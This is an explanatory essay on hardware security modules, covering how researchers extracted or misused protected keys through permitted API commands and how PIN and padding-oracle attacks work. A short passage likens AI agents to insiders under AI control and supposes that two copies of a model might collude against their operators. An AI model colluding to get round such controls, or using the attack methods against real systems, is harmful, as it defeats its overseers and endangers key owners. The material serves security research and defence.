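# How much harm an AI can do with a resource it can use but not extract

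## What does it mean to use something without being able to take it?

Many computer systems hold a secret that other programs constantly need to use but that nobody should be able to copy. A bank, for instance, needs a secret number to check the PIN of every customer who uses a cash machine. These systems usually keep the secret inside a separate device or service that accepts requests, does the work and returns only the result, so whoever sends the requests uses the secret without ever holding it. Banks adopted this arrangement in the 1970s, mainly to protect against their own staff, and companies now apply it to AI systems, which can log in to a service with a password they never see. The arrangement makes the secret hard to steal, but it leaves open how much harm someone can do just by sending requests.

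### Keys, boxes and commands

In cryptography, a key is a long number that controls a calculation. Encryption is a calculation that scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it. The method can be public as long as that key stays secret. When a customer types a PIN, the cash machine encrypts it before sending it to the bank, so somebody tapping the line sees gibberish.

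Banks also used encryption to generate the PINs themselves. *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, describes the IBM scheme that most cash machines followed when he investigated bank fraud in 1992. The bank takes an account number, say 8807012345691715, and encrypts it with a secret "PIN key" by a published method. The result, in hexadecimal (a notation with sixteen digits, 0 to 9 and A to F), is A2CE126C69AEC82D. The bank converts the letters to ordinary digits (A becomes 0, C becomes 2, E becomes 4) and keeps the first four digits, which gives a PIN of 0224. If the customer would rather have 6789, the bank adds an offset of 6565, digit by digit. The offset adds no security, because the scheme depends entirely on keeping the PIN key secret. Anyone who gets hold of that key can forge a card for any customer's account.

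A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The owner computes the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key but can't produce a signature with it. Web browsers depend on this to tell a bank's real site from an imitation. The site's server computes a signature with its private key for each new connection, and the browser checks it.

A hardware security module, or HSM, is a tamper-resistant computer that holds keys like these and carries out commands with them. Anderson calls the bank version "a PC in a safe". His *Tamper Resistance* (2020) describes early models in which opening the lid cut power to the memory, erasing the keys. Later models wrapped the circuits in a membrane full of fine conducting tracks, so that a drill or knife would break a track and trigger the same erasure. The chip in a bank card is a similar device, but smaller and cheaper.

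The legitimate way to use such a resource is through its API, the set of commands that a device or service accepts from outside. A website that shows a Google map gets the map through an API and has no other access to Google's servers. *Security APIs* (Focardi, 2024) lists commands that a bank's hardware security module (HSM) accepts for managing keys, decrypting and re-encrypting PINs, and checking whether a PIN is valid.

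Such an interface is hard to design because its policy must hold whatever commands the caller sends, in any order and with any values, even if the caller is faulty or malicious. Graham Steel defines a security API by this requirement in *Analysis of Security APIs FAQ*. Anderson, Bond and colleagues (2005) go further in *Cryptographic processors*, writing that the designer would usually assume that the opponent already controls the computer to which the HSM is attached.

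To that opponent, the interface is an oracle, meaning anything that answers an attacker's chosen questions using a secret the attacker does not have. A cash machine is an oracle for someone who has found a bank card, because it accepts or rejects each guess at the PIN. With 10,000 possible PINs and a limit of three tries, the finder has a chance of less than one in 3,000 of guessing correctly. Without the limit, anyone willing to make up to 10,000 guesses could learn the PIN from the same machine, even though the PIN and the way the bank stores it have not changed.

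### Why banks wanted this

IBM introduced its PIN system in 1977 with the 3614 series of cash machines, after card forgers had attacked earlier models. The PIN key had to be kept in the bank's computer centre and be available at all hours, since every withdrawal needed it. As Bond and Anderson (2001) explain in *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems*, many programmers and operators could have got at the key if it had been kept in an ordinary program behind ordinary access controls. Banks also doubted that commercial operating systems would ever be good enough to protect PINs from insiders. The solution was to use separate hardware, and Mikhail Atalla had already had the idea of a black box for managing PINs.

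There was some reason to suspect staff. According to Anderson, banks in the English-speaking world were dismissing about one percent of their employees every year for disciplinary reasons, many of them for petty thefts that could easily involve cash machines.

IBM's 3848 was an early attempt to let programmers encrypt traffic between a mainframe and a terminal without getting at the key. It kept a few master keys in memory that lost its contents when someone opened the cabinet, and it encrypted all the other keys under those so that the bank could store them outside the box. Anderson and colleagues call it the first commercial hardware security module (HSM). Anderson had earlier written that the 3848 and related devices "did not solve the problem", because they did only the encryption step and left all other handling of keys and PINs to a program that each bank wrote for itself. Both judgments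 can be right, because a box can hide a key very well while the people around it still see and choose what goes in and what comes out.

Visa had a harder problem, because it wanted banks to share their cash machines even though they had no reason to trust each other. When a customer of one bank uses another bank's machine, the PIN travels through the other bank's computers, which must decrypt it and re-encrypt it under a key the customer's bank can use. If ordinary software does this, a system programmer along the route can read the PIN and forge a card. A dishonest customer could also withdraw money, deny it, and blame that programmer. So Visa required that no single employee of any bank in the network should learn any customer's PIN.

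The Visa Security Module, which dates from the early 1980s and had many clones, performed sensitive operations internally. It was designed so that mainframe programmers would see keys and PINs only in encrypted form. To set up a new cash machine, different people carried separate parts of its key, which only the machine and the module were supposed to combine. Researchers later found that permitted commands, issued in the right order, revealed the secrets the module was meant to protect. Many banks did not use such hardware. Salesmen told Anderson that, of at least 1,000 American banks that did their own processing, only 300 processing centres had bought and installed security modules by late 1990.

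### The insider's position, and the AI agent's

These engineers were guarding against someone with a job, a login and legitimate reasons to send the device commands all day. Smith (2010), who worked on one of IBM's later devices, describes several versions of this person in *Hardware Security Modules*. One goes beyond what the job permits. Another has more permission than the job needs and exploits it. A third is merely careless, and an outsider gets in through the software on that person's computer.

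An AI agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or programs, is in much the same position as Smith's insiders. An agent that answers a company's email or repairs its software needs credentials, which are passwords, tokens or keys that a service accepts as proof of authority. The company can give these to the agent, or it can have a go-between add them to the agent's requests without showing them to the agent. Either way, the agent has legitimate access and can go wrong in each of the ways the insiders can. It is especially similar to the sloppy insider. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, a paper of December 2025, describes attackers without much technical skill who trick AI systems into malicious tasks by writing to them in English.

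AI control means placing restrictions on an AI that should hold even if it works against its operators. Designers of hardware security modules (HSMs) likewise assume that the computer calling the module's API may be hostile. The parallel is weaker for deterrence. Cash-machine security was meant to ensure that systematic fraud took at least two members of staff acting together, and a bank could sack or prosecute both. Requiring two copies of one AI model to act together is probably less of a deterrent, because they don't have separate careers to lose.

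An AI model can also be the resource that someone uses but can't take. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever has them can run the model. Someone who types a question into a chatbot on a website is using the weights but has no copy of them.

### Extraction and misuse

A resource's owner can suffer harm in two ways, through extraction or through misuse. Extraction means obtaining a copy of the resource itself, such as a key, a password or a model's weights. Misuse means getting the resource's interface to do something the owner did not intend, without obtaining a copy.

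Anderson learned of a bank that had to create a shared key with Visa but owned no terminal its security module could talk to. A contractor lent it a laptop that imitated the right kind. Auditors and senior managers created the key on this laptop, which was recording everything, and the contractor later used the recording to decrypt the bank's PIN key. He said he did it for fun, and as far as anyone knows he stole no money. He had extracted the key without needing to break through the security module's physical protection.

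In the misuse case that Anderson and colleagues retell, a large British bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the magnetic strip of the card. After about fifteen years, criminals noticed that they could change the account number on their own card to another customer's, type their own PIN, and empty that customer's account. They never learned the encryption key and didn't need the victim's PIN, because the machine paid out when the PIN they typed matched the one on the card.

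The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives a measure of how much more a thief gets from a copy of a key. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which the Board links to the Chinese government, got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group had a copy of a key that Microsoft used to sign tokens, which prove to a mail server that a user has logged in, and used it to make its own tokens. According to Schneier's *Microsoft Signing Key Stolen by Chinese* (2023), the key should have stayed inside a hardware security module (HSM).

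With the copy, the group could produce signatures on any computer, as fast as it liked, and Microsoft's identity system had no request to log. In March 2024 Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. The key dated from 2016 and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but it still opened mailboxes two years later. Some of the damage came from a separate flaw, which let a key meant only for consumer accounts open the mail of governments and companies as well. Reading the mail did leave traces, which the State Department spotted in a log of mailbox access that Microsoft then supplied only with a premium service. By the time the access ended, the group had downloaded about 60,000 of the department's emails.

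An owner who grants only use keeps some powers that Microsoft had lost. Every use arrives as a request that the owner can record, slow down or refuse, and the owner can cut off a user without replacing the secret. The machines that sell prepaid electricity in student halls and village shops are an example. Each contains an HSM that holds a counter and the secret keys of the local meters. When the machine has sold a set amount of electricity, it stops until the distributor sends an encrypted message to reload it. Someone who steals the machine gets, at most, the credit left on the counter. If the thief could copy the keys, the distributor might have to change the key in every meter in the area.

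These powers help the owner only to the extent that the owner uses them. Smith points out that someone has to decide what services the HSM will provide, under what conditions and on whose authority. Someone also has to monitor its warnings. The security modules that Anderson studied gave a warning when a decrypted key had the wrong form, a sign that someone was experimenting with the system, but the banks usually had no software to pass that warning on to anyone who could act on it.

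Locking up a secret can therefore have three outcomes. The interface may leak the secret, so that a patient user eventually gets a copy, just as someone who finds a bank card can work out its PIN at a machine that allows unlimited guesses. The secret may stay locked up, but the interface may still let an attacker do everything the secret would have allowed. For a spy who wants to read one mailbox tonight, a device that signs any pass on request is as good as the key. Or the interface may do what the owner hoped and keep the harm small, as the counter does when someone steals the vending machine.

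## Can permitted commands be combined to extract a protected key?

Yes, researchers have extracted keys from several kinds of security module using only commands that the manufacturers meant customers to have. Even if a designer has checked that no single command reveals a key, a caller may still be able to extract one by feeding the output of one command to another that expects something else. Bond and Anderson described this family of attacks in 2001, and their simplest examples used a bank module from the 1980s.

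### A key made of zeros

In the Visa Security Module's system, two people each carried one of the two shares of a new cash machine's master key. The module and the machine each combined the shares with XOR ("exclusive or"), which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. For example, 1010 XOR 0110 is 1100. Someone who knows only one share learns nothing about the combined key.

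At the bank, a programmer ran this process by sending commands. One command generated a share, printed it for the courier and returned an encrypted copy to the bank's computer. Another took two encrypted shares and returned the combined key, also encrypted. A programmer who used both commands as intended saw only ciphertext.

However, the module did not check that the two shares were different. XORing any number with itself gives zero, so a programmer who submitted the same encrypted share twice got back a valid master key made up entirely of zeros. The programmer still could not read the share, but now knew the value of a key that the module accepted as genuine.

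Banks wanted cash machines to check PINs even when the network was down, so a third command exported the bank's PIN key encrypted under a cash machine's master key. A programmer could use it to export the PIN key under the key of zeros instead, then decrypt it on any computer and keep a copy. All three commands had a sensible purpose, and none revealed a key on its own.

### One type for two kinds of key

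The Visa module sorted its keys into nine types, so that a command meant for one type would reject the others. But the designers used too few types. They gave the PIN key the same type as the cash machines' master keys, which opened a different route to customers' PINs.

Cash machines also used communications keys, which let them detect tampering with messages. A programmer could type a communications key into the module, which would encrypt it under a cash machine's master key for delivery. A dishonest programmer could instead enter a customer's account number as the communications key and name the PIN key as the master key. The module would then encrypt the account number under the PIN key, which is how a bank calculates a PIN.

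The programmer misused the PIN key without extracting it. The key stayed inside the module, and the programmer had to send new requests for each customer.

Bond and Anderson found the key of zeros by reading through the commands, but finding the attack on key types took a program. The program listed how each command turned one type of data into another, worked out everything a caller could reach by chaining commands, and scanned the results for anything undesirable. Bond (2001) suggests in *Attacks on Cryptoprocessor Transaction Sets* that a human reader might miss such an attack because people tend to assume that encrypted data is safe to reveal, whereas here the encrypted value was itself the secret.

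### Why one key among many is easier to find

Other attacks combine commands with guesswork. Most security modules of the time used DES, an encryption method whose keys have 56 binary digits. There are 2^56 possible keys, so someone who tries them one by one will find a particular key after about 2^55 (36 quadrillion) attempts on average. In 2001, a few thousand volunteers could do that with their spare computer time.

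An attacker who doesn't care which key they find needs far fewer trials. The attacker first has the module generate 65,536 (2^16) keys of the same type and encrypt the same known text under each one, then saves the results in a list. Generating the keys took between a few minutes and a few hours on the devices that Bond and Anderson examined. Next, the attacker uses an ordinary computer to encrypt the same text under successive trial keys and looks up each result in the list. Each trial tests all 2^16 keys at once, so the expected work falls from about 2^55 trials to about 2^55 ÷ 2^16 = 2^39, which took a few days on a home PC.

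Knowing one key is usually enough to extract others, because the caller chooses which key of the right type will protect a command's output. An attacker who knows one master key's value, even if the key was newly generated for a nonexistent cash machine, can have the module encrypt the others under it and then decrypt them. Eight of the Visa module's nine key types were vulnerable to this attack.

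Bond points out that limiting key generation would not have solved the problem. Because most keys were kept outside these modules, an attacker could submit random digits as though they were an encrypted key. The module would decrypt them into other random digits and treat the result as a key. DES keys contain check digits, but a random number has the right ones about once in 256 tries.

Bond and Anderson tried the search on a security module made by Prism, whose devices were common in the prepaid electricity business. Staff loaded its master key in shares, and after each share the module returned a test value so that they could catch typing errors. Any user could add more shares afterwards. An attacker who added 2^16 chosen shares got a test value for each resulting variant of the master key. Finding any one variant revealed the original, because the attacker knew how they differed. Bond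 and Anderson extracted the master key from a real device this way.

### The IBM 4758

The software that IBM supplied to banks for its 4758 had about 150 commands, compared with about 25 in Prism's standard set. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, called this kind of growth "the inevitable evolution of the Swiss army knife". With 150 commands, there are 3,375,000 possible sequences of three, even before counting the choice of keys and values for each step. Nobody can review that many by hand.

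The 4758 protected its important keys with triple DES, which encrypts three times using a key made of two DES halves. The designers relied on the fact that searching all 2^112 combinations of two halves is infeasible. But the software did not record which halves belonged together, so a caller could swap halves between keys and search for each half separately. This reduced the attacker's work to two DES searches of at most 2^56 keys each.

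For compatibility with older equipment, the 4758 could generate keys with two identical halves. These behave exactly like single DES keys, so the search among 2^16 keys works on them. An attacker who found two such keys could swap their halves to make a key that the module treated as full strength. The attacker knew the value of this new key, and the module would export its other keys encrypted under it.

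In 2001, Mike Bond and his Cambridge colleague Richard Clayton combined permitted commands to extract a protected key from an IBM 4758. According to the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, they needed about 20 minutes of uninterrupted access to the device, one employee's permission to combine key parts, a $995 circuit board and about two days of searching. IBM had designed the system so that extraction would take a conspiracy, but this attack needed only one insider. It relied entirely on how the commands were specified, so a perfectly built 4758 would have been just as vulnerable.

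People who carried key shares could attack the 4758 in another way. The device recorded each key's purpose by XORing a label into the key that protected it. Someone who altered their share by the right amount could replace one label with another without knowing the whole key. A PIN key could then enter the module as an ordinary data key, and ordinary encryption commands could be used to calculate PINs with it. IBM's manual described this relabelling as a way to import keys from older products.

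In response to a draft of Bond and Anderson's work, IBM said that banks could test each key when they imported it. Bond and Anderson answered that the last person to add a share could build two keys, send the correct one for testing and keep the altered one for the attack. They also noticed that if every user had to test a key before using it, dividing the key among more people would reduce security, because any one carrier of a share could collude with any one user.

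In February 2002 IBM released a new version that separated the job of altering a key from the job of confirming it. It also stopped the export of full-strength keys under keys with identical halves. The new version included switches to turn the fixes off, for banks that wanted the upgrade for reasons other than security.

Two commands added later, for sending keys and PINs to the chips in bank cards, reopened the problem. Adida, Bond and colleagues (2005) examined them in *A Note on EMV Secure Messaging in the IBM 4758 CCA*. Card manufacturers use different message formats, so the caller supplies a template of up to 4,096 bytes and tells the module where to insert the secret. The module then encrypts the whole message. A caller who puts the secret at the end and discards that part of the result has the encryption of a text entirely of their choosing, which is enough to forge messages to the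 card.

The same freedom lets a caller guess an exportable key one byte at a time. If a block contains one byte of the key and otherwise known text, it has only 256 possible encryptions, which the caller can prepare in advance and compare with the actual output. The caller then shifts the key along and repeats the process for the next byte. A key of k bytes takes 256 × k requests, or 4,096 for a 16-byte triple-DES key, whereas blind guessing would have to cover 256^k possibilities.

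This evidence is weaker than the evidence from 2001 because Adida and colleagues argued from IBM's documentation and reported no test on a device. Unlike the forgery, the byte-by-byte attack also assumes that the module accepts a position in the middle of a block, which the documentation did not rule out.

The Visa module had a short, focused list of commands and still failed, so the number of commands alone does not explain the 4758's failure. Bond thought that the 4758 had become too complicated to check, and that the Visa module had merged things its designers should have kept apart. He advised designers to treat each key as a single indivisible object, keep keys with known values out of the system, avoid giving one type two roles and restrict key generation.

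### A standard that let one key wrap and decrypt

The Visa and IBM command sets were mainly for banks, but PKCS#11 is a general standard. RSA Security first published it in 1995 so that any program could work with any manufacturer's device. Smart cards, USB security keys and large HSMs all use it. The standard's term for such a device is "token", which is unrelated to the login tokens that Storm-0558 forged.

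A PKCS#11 device gives the calling program a reference to each key, not the key itself. Each key has switches, called attributes, that control what a caller may do with it. If a key is marked "sensitive", nobody should be able to read it outside the device. If it is also marked "extractable", the device may still export it in encrypted form, for backup or for use in another device. Encrypting one key under another for export is called wrapping.

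Clulow (2003) pointed out in *On the Security of PKCS #11* that the standard lets a single key have permission both to wrap other keys and to decrypt ordinary data. A caller can use such a key to extract a sensitive key with two commands and no brute-force search, first wrapping the sensitive key and then decrypting the result. The device cannot distinguish a wrapped key from an encrypted message, so it returns the sensitive key in readable form.

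Forbidding that pair of permissions isn't enough, because a caller may be able to switch one off before switching the other on. Even if the device prevents that, a wrapped key carries no record of what it was for. Someone can import it twice, once as a wrapping key and once as a decryption key, or import the copies into two devices that can't check each other's keys. When secgroup, a security research group at Ca' Foscari University in Venice, tried three patches against three simple versions of the attack on a software token, each patch stopped only one version, so an owner had to install all three.

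RSA's designers had promised that even an attacker who stole a user's PIN or took over the connection could not compromise sensitive keys, "since a key that is sensitive will always remain sensitive". Clulow considered this promise broken by an attack that uses a PKCS#11 command to XOR chosen patterns into a key. The attack produces 2^16 related keys, and the search described earlier then recovers the original. He did not count wrapping and decrypting as a break, because it works only on keys that the owner has allowed the device to export.

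*A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud* (Focardi and Luccio, 2021) took a harsher view. It treated wrapping and decrypting as already a plain breach of the promise, since a sensitive key ends up readable outside the device. The official usage guide, last updated in 2014, still included the promise. Version 3.0 of the standard, the latest at the time of the paper, did not mention the attacks, and researchers had asked the standards body, without success, to adopt a safer form of wrapping. The likely obstacle, which Clulow had identified in 2003, was that a new format for wrapped keys would not work with existing equipment.

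### Searching for attacks by machine

Programs have searched for these combinations since the early 1990s, when Dennis Longley and Simon Rigby found what Focardi and Luccio regard as the first true attack on a security API. Longley and Rigby did not identify the device, which later turned out to be an HSM made by Eracom for cash-machine networks.

A search of an abstract model can find an attack that doesn't work on the real device. In *Attacking and fixing PKCS#11 security tokens*, Bortolozzo, Centenaro and colleagues (2010) address this with a tool called Tookan. Tookan queries a device to learn which commands and attributes it supports, and builds a model of it. A model checker, a program that explores the possible sequences of commands, then searches the model for a sequence that exposes a key. If it finds one, Tookan runs it on the device to check that it works. Of 17 commercial tokens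 tested, 9 were vulnerable, and the other 8 had severely restricted functions.

secgroup's running table of results grew to 18 devices, 10 of them with at least one attack. For six of those ten, the first flaw Tookan found was that the device returned a sensitive key in plain form when a program asked for it. The counts above therefore do not show that all nine manufacturers fell for a clever combination of commands. The standard already forbids returning a sensitive key in plain form, so a better standard would not prevent that mistake.

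Every PKCS#11 device in the table that could wrap sensitive keys was vulnerable to some attack. The safe devices were safe because they could not wrap those keys, so their owners could not use the standard way to back up a key or move it to a replacement device.

*Adaptive Exploit Generation against Security APIs* (Biehl and Künnemann, 2024) extended this kind of search to three interfaces: PKCS#11, the Web Cryptography API built into browsers, and the YubiHSM2, a small commercial HSM. The software finds a sequence of commands and turns it into a working demonstration. This took less than a twentieth of a second for PKCS#11, one to forty seconds for the YubiHSM2, and from about 90 seconds to just over five minutes for the browser interface. Biehl and Künnemann gave every configuration at least one vulnerable key, so these times measure the speed of the search, not how often real systems are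 at risk.

The three interfaces differed in how much a careful owner could do to protect a key. In the browser interface, the attack always worked on keys marked extractable, while other keys could never be exported, even in encrypted form. The YubiHSM2 was better designed. When it exports a key, it includes the key's permissions in the encrypted package and protects them against alteration, so nobody can import the key again with a new role. It also keeps wrapped keys distinct from ordinary encrypted data, so a caller can't pass one off as the other. In the YubiHSM2 tests, the attacker had the large advantage of already knowing the value of a wrapping key.

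Describing the interfaces in a form the computer could search took most of the time. An undergraduate needed two months to write the models and their annotations, while the searches took minutes at most. Anyone who can write such a description more quickly, whether to defend a system or to attack it, can do the rest with little extra effort.

### What a proof covers

The same tools that search a model of an interface for attacks can sometimes help prove mathematically that the model contains none, however many commands the attacker sends.

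Focardi and Luccio produced such a proof for PKCS#11 without removing any commands. They relied on an attribute, introduced in 2004, that lets a sensitive key leave the device only when wrapped with a key that a security officer has marked as trusted. The standard includes no instructions for choosing or managing trusted keys, so they wrote rules. A special user, the key manager, creates each trusted key inside the device. That key may wrap and unwrap other keys but may never encrypt or decrypt data or leave the device.

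These rules block the known attacks. An attacker can't wrap a key and then decrypt it, because no trusted key can decrypt data. An attacker also can't bring in a wrapping key with a known value, because trusted keys must originate inside the device. No one can export a trusted key and import it again with different permissions. Focardi and Luccio used the proof tool Tamarin to show that an attacker with an ordinary user's full access could not extract a sensitive key. The proof holds for any number of users, keys and sessions. They also showed how to apply the rules on Amazon's cloud HSM service.

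The proof assumes that the security officer and the key managers follow the rules and that no attacker can log in as one of them. This is reasonable, since the programs that face the outside world use ordinary accounts and are much more exposed. The model covers only the part of the standard that deals with encryption and wrapping under shared secret keys, and leaves out the public-key commands. It also assumes that nobody can decrypt anything without the right key. A model of this kind would not include a search like the one that broke the 4758 unless someone deliberately added it.

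Functions outside the model have caused trouble in practice. The Tookan researchers had proposed a safe configuration called secure templates, in which a new key could either encrypt data or wrap other keys, and an imported key could only encrypt and unwrap. The developers of Caml Crush, a program that sits in front of a PKCS#11 device and filters out dangerous commands, adopted these rules. But they also allowed a function that the original analysis had not included, message authentication codes, which show whether anyone has altered a message.

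*A Provably Secure PKCS#11 Configuration Without Authenticated Attributes* (Stanley-Oakes, 2018) showed that a caller using the Caml Crush filter could export an encryption key and re-import it as an authentication key. Some encryption and authentication methods are safe separately but completely insecure when they share a key, so the filter protected only those owners whose methods happened to be safe together. Caml Crush's alternative rules attached a protected record of permissions to each exported key, but the key that protected the record was stored in plain text in the filter's configuration file.

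Proofs can also contain mistakes. In *Strands Rocq*, Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2025) rewrote an earlier pen-and-paper proof about key-management rules, by two of the same researchers, so that a computer could check every step. The published proof had missed some cases. The theorem still held once they fixed the gap, and the work also let them prove new results, including that the secure templates configuration keeps its keys secret.

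A proof about commands also depends on the device carrying out those commands correctly. *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019), from Ledger, which makes hardware for storing cryptocurrency, describes an HSM that did not. Ledger's researchers assumed that an attacker had taken over the computer attached to the HSM but had no password for the HSM itself. They sent the HSM many slightly corrupted versions of valid PKCS#11 messages and found 14 flaws, all memory-handling errors in its software. One of these flaws let them run their own programs inside the HSM without logging in, and those programs could copy every secret key.

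Ledger stresses that it attacked one manufacturer's implementation, not the PKCS#11 standard. No choice of attributes or trusted keys would have prevented the attack, because it bypassed the rules that enforce them. The researchers also got around the check on software updates and installed a hidden program that survived later updates. According to CERT-EU's *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019), the manufacturer was Gemalto, and the device had passed validation at Level 3 of FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. Gemalto corrected the flaws.

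In a 2025 case, testers with physical access to an Entrust nShield appliance used its front USB port to get into the server that surrounds the HSM, which is a separate, smaller device. Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* (2025) states that they did not reach the HSM or its keys, and that no customer had reported such an attack. If the manufacturer's account is right, the HSM protected its keys even after the testers got into the server. However, an intruder who controls that server is also well placed to send the HSM commands.

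Even a correct device with a proven configuration will execute those commands. Focardi and Luccio write that they cannot guarantee anything about how an attacker uses the keys. An attacker who gains an ordinary user's access can decrypt any message and sign any document that the user could, for as long as the access lasts.

Busi and colleagues proved that the secure templates configuration never reveals the keys it is meant to protect. Stanley-Oakes had set a stricter requirement, that data encrypted or signed through the interface should be as safe as the encryption and signature methods themselves, but the configuration doesn't meet it. An attacker can encrypt a key of their own, have the device import it as if it were a genuine wrapped key, and wait for someone to protect data with it. The attacker can then read that data, even though the device's own keys remain secret.

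## How much can be learned from a device that only answers yes or no?

A caller who can choose the questions can learn a complete secret from a device that only answers yes or no. One answer reveals little, but a program can ask thousands of questions an hour. These attacks repeat a single command many times, unlike most of those in the previous section, which combined several commands. Researchers have used them to work out PINs, decrypt web traffic and copy keys as they are loaded into a device. In one case, they signed a message with a Facebook key without learning the key.

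### A PIN check that answers other questions

When a customer types a PIN into a cash machine, the bank's HSM reports only whether it is right. A dishonest programmer at the bank can also send guesses to the HSM. Finding a PIN by trying the 10,000 possibilities one at a time takes about 5,000 guesses on average. A typical HSM in 2003 could check about 60 guesses a second on top of its normal work, so finding each PIN took almost a minute and a half on average, a risk that banks considered acceptable.

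Bond and Zieliński (2003), in *Decimalisation table attacks for PIN cracking*, cut the average number of guesses per PIN to 15, few enough for an attacker to collect about 7,000 PINs in a half-hour lunch break. They exploited the last step of IBM's PIN scheme, in which the HSM uses a table to turn the first four hexadecimal digits of the encrypted account number into a PIN. The caller supplied this table with each request, and many HSMs accepted any table.

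Suppose the programmer sends a table that turns 7 into 1 and everything else into 0, and offers 0000 as the PIN. The HSM converts the four hidden digits with this table and compares the result with 0000. They match only if none of the hidden digits is a 7. The HSM has carried out an ordinary PIN check, but the programmer has learned whether the customer's PIN contains a 7. (If the customer has changed the PIN, the programmer also needs the offset, which the bank does not keep secret.)

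A wrong guess in the ordinary check rules out one PIN. Asking whether the PIN contains a 7 rules out 3,439 PINs if the answer is no and 6,561 if it is yes.

The simplest version of the attack tests each digit in turn, then tries the possible orders of the digits it has found. This takes about 24 questions on average and at most 46. The faster version chooses each table based on the earlier answers, so that yes and no are about equally likely. Over all 10,000 PINs, it takes 15 questions on average and at most 24. In one sample run, the PIN was 3491. The first question was, in effect, whether the PIN contained a 0 or a 6, and the answer of no left 4,096 candidates. Later answers reduced these to 1,695, 1,326, 736, 302, 194, 84, 48, 24, 6, 4 and 2, and the thirteenth question identified the PIN.

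Bond and Zieliński carried out the attack on an IBM 4758. For the Visa module, they checked it only against the written specification. The HSM requires each trial PIN in encrypted form, which a programmer may be unable to produce. A third version of the attack therefore starts with an encrypted PIN that the customer has typed correctly, and varies the table and the offset instead. It takes 16.5 questions on average.

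### Counting what an answer reveals

One yes-or-no answer can divide the possible PINs into two groups, two answers into four, and k answers into 2^k. Identifying one of 10,000 equally likely PINs therefore takes at least log2(10,000), or about 13.3, answers on average. Some PINs may take fewer, but only if others take more. The attack's figure of 15 is close to this minimum.

How much an answer reveals depends on how predictable it was. If the chance of a yes is p, the answer gives on average −p log2(p) − (1−p) log2(1−p) bits of information. The maximum is one bit, when yes and no are equally likely. For an ordinary PIN guess, p is 1 in 10,000, and the answer gives about 0.0015 bits. For the first question in the sample run, p was 0.4096, and the answer gave about 0.98 bits, more than 600 times as much. The HSM returned a single yes or no in both cases, so a designer who looked only at output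 size would have seen no difference.

The remedy is to stop the caller from changing the table. If a PIN method works only with the standard table, the HSM can reject any other. If banks have their own tables, the HSM can check that a table produces the full range of digits, but this does not stop the third version of the attack, which alters the genuine table only slightly. Bond and Zieliński concluded that full protection required a cryptographic check that the bank had authorised the table. With this check, a dishonest programmer can only guess one PIN at a time.

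### Why an error message is an answer

Many encryption methods work only on data of a fixed size, so the sender fills up a shorter message with extra bytes, called padding. The receiving system decrypts the message, then checks the padding and often returns an error if it is malformed. Because the check happens after decryption, the error reveals something about the decrypted text. A padding oracle is a system whose reactions reveal whether a submitted ciphertext decrypts to correctly padded data.

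The attacker alters a captured ciphertext in ways that have a known effect on the hidden text and sees which alterations the system accepts. Serge Vaudenay published a simple version of this attack in 2002. It applies to CBC, a common way of encrypting a long message in blocks. The receiver decrypts each block and XORs the result with the previous block of ciphertext, so changing a byte in one block of ciphertext makes the same change to the corresponding byte of text in the next block.

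In the padding that Vaudenay attacked, the value of each byte is the number of padding bytes, so one byte of padding has the value 1 and two bytes both have the value 2. The attacker tries different values for the last byte of the preceding block until the system accepts the padding, which most likely means that the hidden text now ends in 1. Since the attacker knows what change produced that 1, they can work out the original byte and then move on to the one before it. Each byte takes at most about 256 tries, as in the byte-by-byte attack on the IBM 4758.

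Daniel Bleichenbacher had published the first attack of this kind in 1998, against RSA, the public-key method that web servers then used to set up encrypted connections. RSA treats a message as a large number m. The public key is two numbers, n and e, and the ciphertext c is the remainder when m^e is divided by n. Without knowing m, an attacker can choose a number s and replace c with c·s^e mod n, which decrypts to m·s mod n.

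The padding format, called PKCS#1 v1.5, requires the decrypted number to begin with the bytes 0 and 2. At least eight random non-zero bytes follow, then a zero, then the message. If n is k bytes long and B = 2^(8(k−2)), every number that begins with 0 and 2 lies between 2B and 3B. So whenever the server accepts an altered ciphertext, the attacker knows that

2B ≤ m·s mod n < 3B.

Each accepted value of s rules out more values of m, until only one is left.

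Bleichenbacher's paper put the number of queries his attack needs at about a million, according to *Everlasting ROBOT* (Kario, 2023). In tests on 1,024-bit keys reported in *Efficient Padding Oracle Attacks on Cryptographic Hardware* (Bardou, Focardi and colleagues, 2012), the original method took 215,982 queries on average, with a median of 163,183.

The attacker uses most of the queries to get the first few yes answers. An altered ciphertext decrypts to a number with the right first two bytes about once in 65,536 tries, and for a 1,024-bit key only 36 percent of those also meet the rest of the format. Nearly every answer at this stage is an uninformative no. After that, the attacker can choose values of s for which a yes is reasonably likely, as in the attack on PINs. This later stage reveals nearly all of the message but, by Bleichenbacher's rough formula, takes fewer than 6,000 of about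 372,000 queries.

### Keys on their way into a device

Bardou and colleagues applied this attack to smart cards and USB security keys that follow the PKCS#11 standard. These devices have a command for importing a key that another party has encrypted. The device decrypts the key, checks the padding and stores the result without showing it to the caller. If the padding is wrong, it returns an error code. Someone who has captured an encrypted key can send altered versions of it to this command and learn the key from the errors. Owners can defend against dangerous combinations of commands by allowing callers only a few, but this doesn't stop the attack if importing keys is one of them.

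The researchers also made Bleichenbacher's method faster. They found a way to divide the hidden number as well as multiply it, which let them skip many values of s that could not succeed. With a 1,024-bit key, the improved attack took a mean of 49,001 queries and a median of 14,501. The mean is much higher because some runs take far longer than the rest.

The cost depended heavily on which mistakes the device reported:

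| What the device accepts | Original method, mean / median queries | Improved method, mean / median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Anything that begins with 0 and 2 | 38,625 / 22,641 | 9,374 / 3,768 |
| Correct padding, with a key of any length | 215,982 / 163,183 | 49,001 / 14,501 |
| Correct padding, with a key of exactly the expected length | too slow to measure | 18,040,221 / 12,525,835 |

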